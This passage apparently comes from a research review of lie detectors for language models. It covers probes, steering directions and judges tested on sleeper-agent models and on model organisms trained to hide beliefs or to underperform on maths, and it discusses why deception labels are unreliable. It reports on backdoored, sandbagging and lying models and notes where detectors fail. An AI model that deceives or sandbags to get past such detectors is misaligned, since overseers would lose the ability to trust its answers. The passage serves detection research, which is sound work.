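The deceptive runs scored more than twice as high as the naive liar's, although both gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma concludes that the score measures a conflict between what the model knows and what it writes.

The trigger word may be a simpler explanation. A text of 11 tokens has at most 11 nonzero singular values, so at most three fall outside the top eight. Adding three tokens doubles that maximum to six. Only the deceptive prompts contain the trigger, and the two conditions without it score almost the same. Adding the trigger word to the naive liar's prompts would test this explanation.

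It is also doubtful that the naive liar lacks the correct answers. Both models started from the same GPT-2. If the fine-tuning used only the 25 training facts, any correct answer the sleeper agent has for a held-out fact came from GPT-2, so the naive liar probably has it too. If GPT-2 hadn't learned the fact, the sleeper agent isn't lying about it. Because the naive liar is a separate model, any comparison with it also reflects whatever else the two rounds of fine-tuning changed.

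### Larger models and matched lengths

Nyoma also tested three models without fine-tuning, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Nyoma used a story prompt to tell each model that the true answer was wrong and that it should stay in character, and kept only facts that the model knew and then lied about. The lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer on all 18 facts for Qwen2.5-1.5B, all 40 for Qwen2.5-7B and all 34 for Phi-3-mini. The lie also ranked higher in a bluffing game where the models made up their own lies, on 24 facts for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 for Phi-3-mini.

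Because the story prompts were longer than the plain questions, Nyoma repeated the test on 20 geography facts with Qwen2.5-1.5B and padded the honest prompts to the same length. The padding raised the average honest score from 0.160 to 0.179, but the lies still scored higher on all 20 facts, with an average of 0.238 and an AUROC of 1.0.

The main weakness is that every lie follows a story instruction, while every honest answer follows filler made of one repeated word. Matching the length doesn't fully match the prompts, because repeated words probably add fewer independent patterns than an instruction of the same length. The small sample is a lesser concern, since twenty out of twenty would happen by chance only about once in a million tries.

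Comparing lies with hallucinations addresses the question of mistakes more directly, because both come from the same model. In Qwen2.5-7B, honest answers averaged 0.198, hallucinations 0.227 and lies 0.279. In Phi-3-mini, the averages were 0.117, 0.198 and 0.300, with no overlap between the groups. Being wrong or unsure therefore raised the average by 36% of the gap between honest answers and lies in Qwen2.5-7B, and by 44% in Phi-3-mini. The rest of the gap could come from the model knowing that its answer is false, or from the story prompt.

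*Rift* also tested logistic-regression probes. A probe trained on lies about geography had an AUROC of 1.0 on science and history, and one trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.0 in four other languages, even with matched prompt lengths. Transfer between model families was less robust. When a probe was transferred from Qwen to Phi-3, matching the lengths reduced its AUROC from 0.96 to nearly 0, and Nyoma couldn't tell whether length had driven the original result or the filler had disrupted Phi-3. These tests compared lies only with honest answers, so they don't show whether the probes would flag mistakes too.

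### A direction that failed to steer

*Rift* does use a difference of means for steering. Nyoma averaged the lie-minus-honest differences in Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested the resulting direction on eight held-out facts, at several layers and strengths. For none of the eight did subtracting the direction from the lying run restore the truth, or adding it to the honest run produce a plausible false answer.

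An earlier, looser criterion counted any output without the correct word as a lie, so adding the direction scored 8 out of 8. The outputs were mostly nonsense, such as "Snowfall" instead of "Everest". When the direction was added at moderate strength, the model's answer was that it wasn't sure.

Eight facts are too few to rule out a modest effect. If steering worked on 31% of facts, it would still fail on all eight about 5% of the time. Steering has succeeded in larger models, so the failure may be specific to this small model or to a direction that mostly represents storytelling.

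Nyoma describes deception as readable but not writable, using different vectors to test the two parts of this claim. The evidence for "readable" is a mean AUROC of 0.933 across model families, obtained by logistic regression on each activation's similarity to 48 reference prompts. Nyoma did not report how well the steering direction itself detects lies.

Steering worked slightly better on the smaller GPT-2 sleeper agent, raising the average number of correct answers to triggered prompts from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20. The 7.7 correct answers before steering suggest that the trigger often failed to make the model lie about held-out facts, so the labels may be unreliable.

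### Why reliable labels are hard to get

All of these comparisons depend on knowing what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate one. Their paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal.

Some deceptive behaviour may be only a reflex. An opossum plays dead when threatened, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be more like the opossum. To tell the difference, researchers can change what the target of the deception seems to believe and see whether the behaviour adapts. A dog that keeps whining at the door when its owner is obviously sceptical has probably just learned that whining gets it outside.

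Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but surrounded the dialogue with descriptions of the agent's posture and gaze, as in a novel. MASK would label this answer dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. If the model takes the scene as fiction, it may not intend to mislead anyone.

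A prompt can also turn a lie into a mistake by changing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. When told to stop role-playing, Gemini almost always dropped a MASK character but usually kept claiming to be Qwen. They argue that Gemini had come to believe the claim. They doubt that it was just persistently following its system prompt, because it gave up the identity easily when the prompt said to "pretend" to be Qwen.

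One workaround, used by Liars' Bench, is to ignore intent and count as a lie any statement the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues reply that this still requires knowing what the model believes. It can also include statements that mislead nobody. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* (2026), an account of the group's entry in the lie-detection competition, gives an example from Liars' Bench in which the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg.

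Another workaround is to use the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes there that it plans to deceive, it is fairly safe to label the answer deceptive. But this method catches only the lies that the model planned in writing, and it labels any other deception honest. A detector could then do well on the dataset by picking up the written plan.

### Models with verified beliefs

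Cooney and colleagues tried to address part of this challenge in their June 2026 study for the UK AI Security Institute. They surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that the models in most families hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. The developers of three families had checked only the models' behaviour.

Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. The unmodified Llama-3.3-70B, the base for many of these organisms, wrongly implied that it had a hidden goal by answering yes to 4 of 22 questions. It also claimed to have four other traits it had never been trained to have, on 17.5 to 20% of questions about them. Two newer Qwen models did so on 0 to 2.5%. These false confessions are probably mistakes rather than lies.

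Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some deliberately made mistakes on maths questions written in English. Others believed the user was a woman, or believed the user was a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers first prompted the model to behave this way, then fine-tuned it on lightly edited transcripts without the prompt. They kept only responses in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

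The training data included that reasoning, so it might also have been a learned habit. The researchers checked this with new tasks that involve the belief only indirectly, such as a French translation in which the past participle depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the intended gender 60% of the time when based on the older Qwen model and 78% when based on the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

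The study tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe comes from instruction pairs and averages its scores over the reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it just lied and uses the activation at its yes-or-no answer.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and uses the probabilities of the two answers.
- The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the whole conversation, including the chain of thought but not the system prompt.

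The study reports no separate result for a difference of means. It was one of the options in the search that tuned the probes, along with logistic regression and a small neural network, but the paper doesn't report which option the search selected.

### Better on prompted lies, worse on trained ones

The researchers first tested the detectors on prompted lies about trivia questions the models could answer. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Rank correlations between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging, but a probe that detected only falsehood could have shown the same improvement, because the lies were false answers and the honest replies were answers to questions the model knew.

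Results on the trained organisms were much worse. The table gives median scores.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge's balanced accuracy on the trained organisms was 0.82.

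The two probes ranked the trained organisms' answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.75, so the difference in balanced accuracy between 0.52 and 0.65 probably comes mostly from where their cutoffs fell. If the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of up to 0.68. A better cutoff might therefore raise the Apollo probe's accuracy above chance, but the probe would still be a weak detector.

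The honest examples here were also harder to tell apart from the lies, because a model organism that falsely denies knowing the user's gender also truthfully denies knowing the user's age. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the task, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the same gender secret. The Apollo probe still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50, so training can't be the main reason it failed on this secret. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

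The judge had an advantage because the researchers had discarded responses whose reasoning didn't reveal the model's belief. Its results on older models suggest that it depends heavily on that reasoning. On prompted lies from Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't normally write out its reasoning first, the judge scored 0.53 and the Apollo probe 0.84. Under the judge's instructions, an honest error didn't count as a lie, but a wrong trivia answer alone rarely shows whether the model lied or was mistaken. The probe didn't have to make that distinction, because the test included few if any honest mistakes.

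Verifying beliefs is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both point out. To show that a model is lying, researchers need a way to detect the lie, so their tests leave out lies that no current method can reveal. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors can't yet support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful alongside other tools in an audit.

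### Other attempts to check beliefs

Careful labelling can still leave many doubtful cases. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models questions neutrally and then under pressure, and treated a changed answer as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed these cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. The sycophancy labels were especially unreliable, because a hint sometimes changes an uncertain model's answer at random. Counting only the changes towards the user's opinion makes some of these random changes look like lies.

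Some of Hopkins and colleagues' other examples may be mistakes about the model's own reasoning. In one, a model picks a wrong answer because it is marked with a star, then explains its choice without mentioning the star. They suggest that the model may have no access to the real cause of its choice, in which case its explanation is false but sincere.

EleutherAI tested whether a judge could tell lies from honest ignorance when both were worded identically. It collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it always got wrong, and followed each with the same denial of knowledge. Three judges separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Another model's ability to answer the questions, that of Qwen 3.5 9B, predicted which denials were false better than the judges did, with an AUROC of about 0.82, presumably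 because models learn from much of the same text. A probe tested on identical denials should therefore beat this baseline before anyone credits it with detecting the model's own knowledge.

EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes for the competition, most of them differences of means, and often saw good development scores fall to chance or below on new data. When it later tested five probes on a wider collection, each ranked lies below honest answers on at least one dataset. One direction was the difference between cases where a model obeyed an instruction to lie and cases where it stayed honest despite the instruction. This cancels the effect of the instruction, but the direction can still contain the difference between right and wrong answers.

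Smith and colleagues think the labelling problem is difficult but not hopeless. One of their proposals avoids labelling individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards successful lying, and only one gets the lie detector. If the detector works, the model with it should win more than half the time. The researchers would still have to vary the game, because in a game like Werewolf a detector could succeed just by identifying a player's role.
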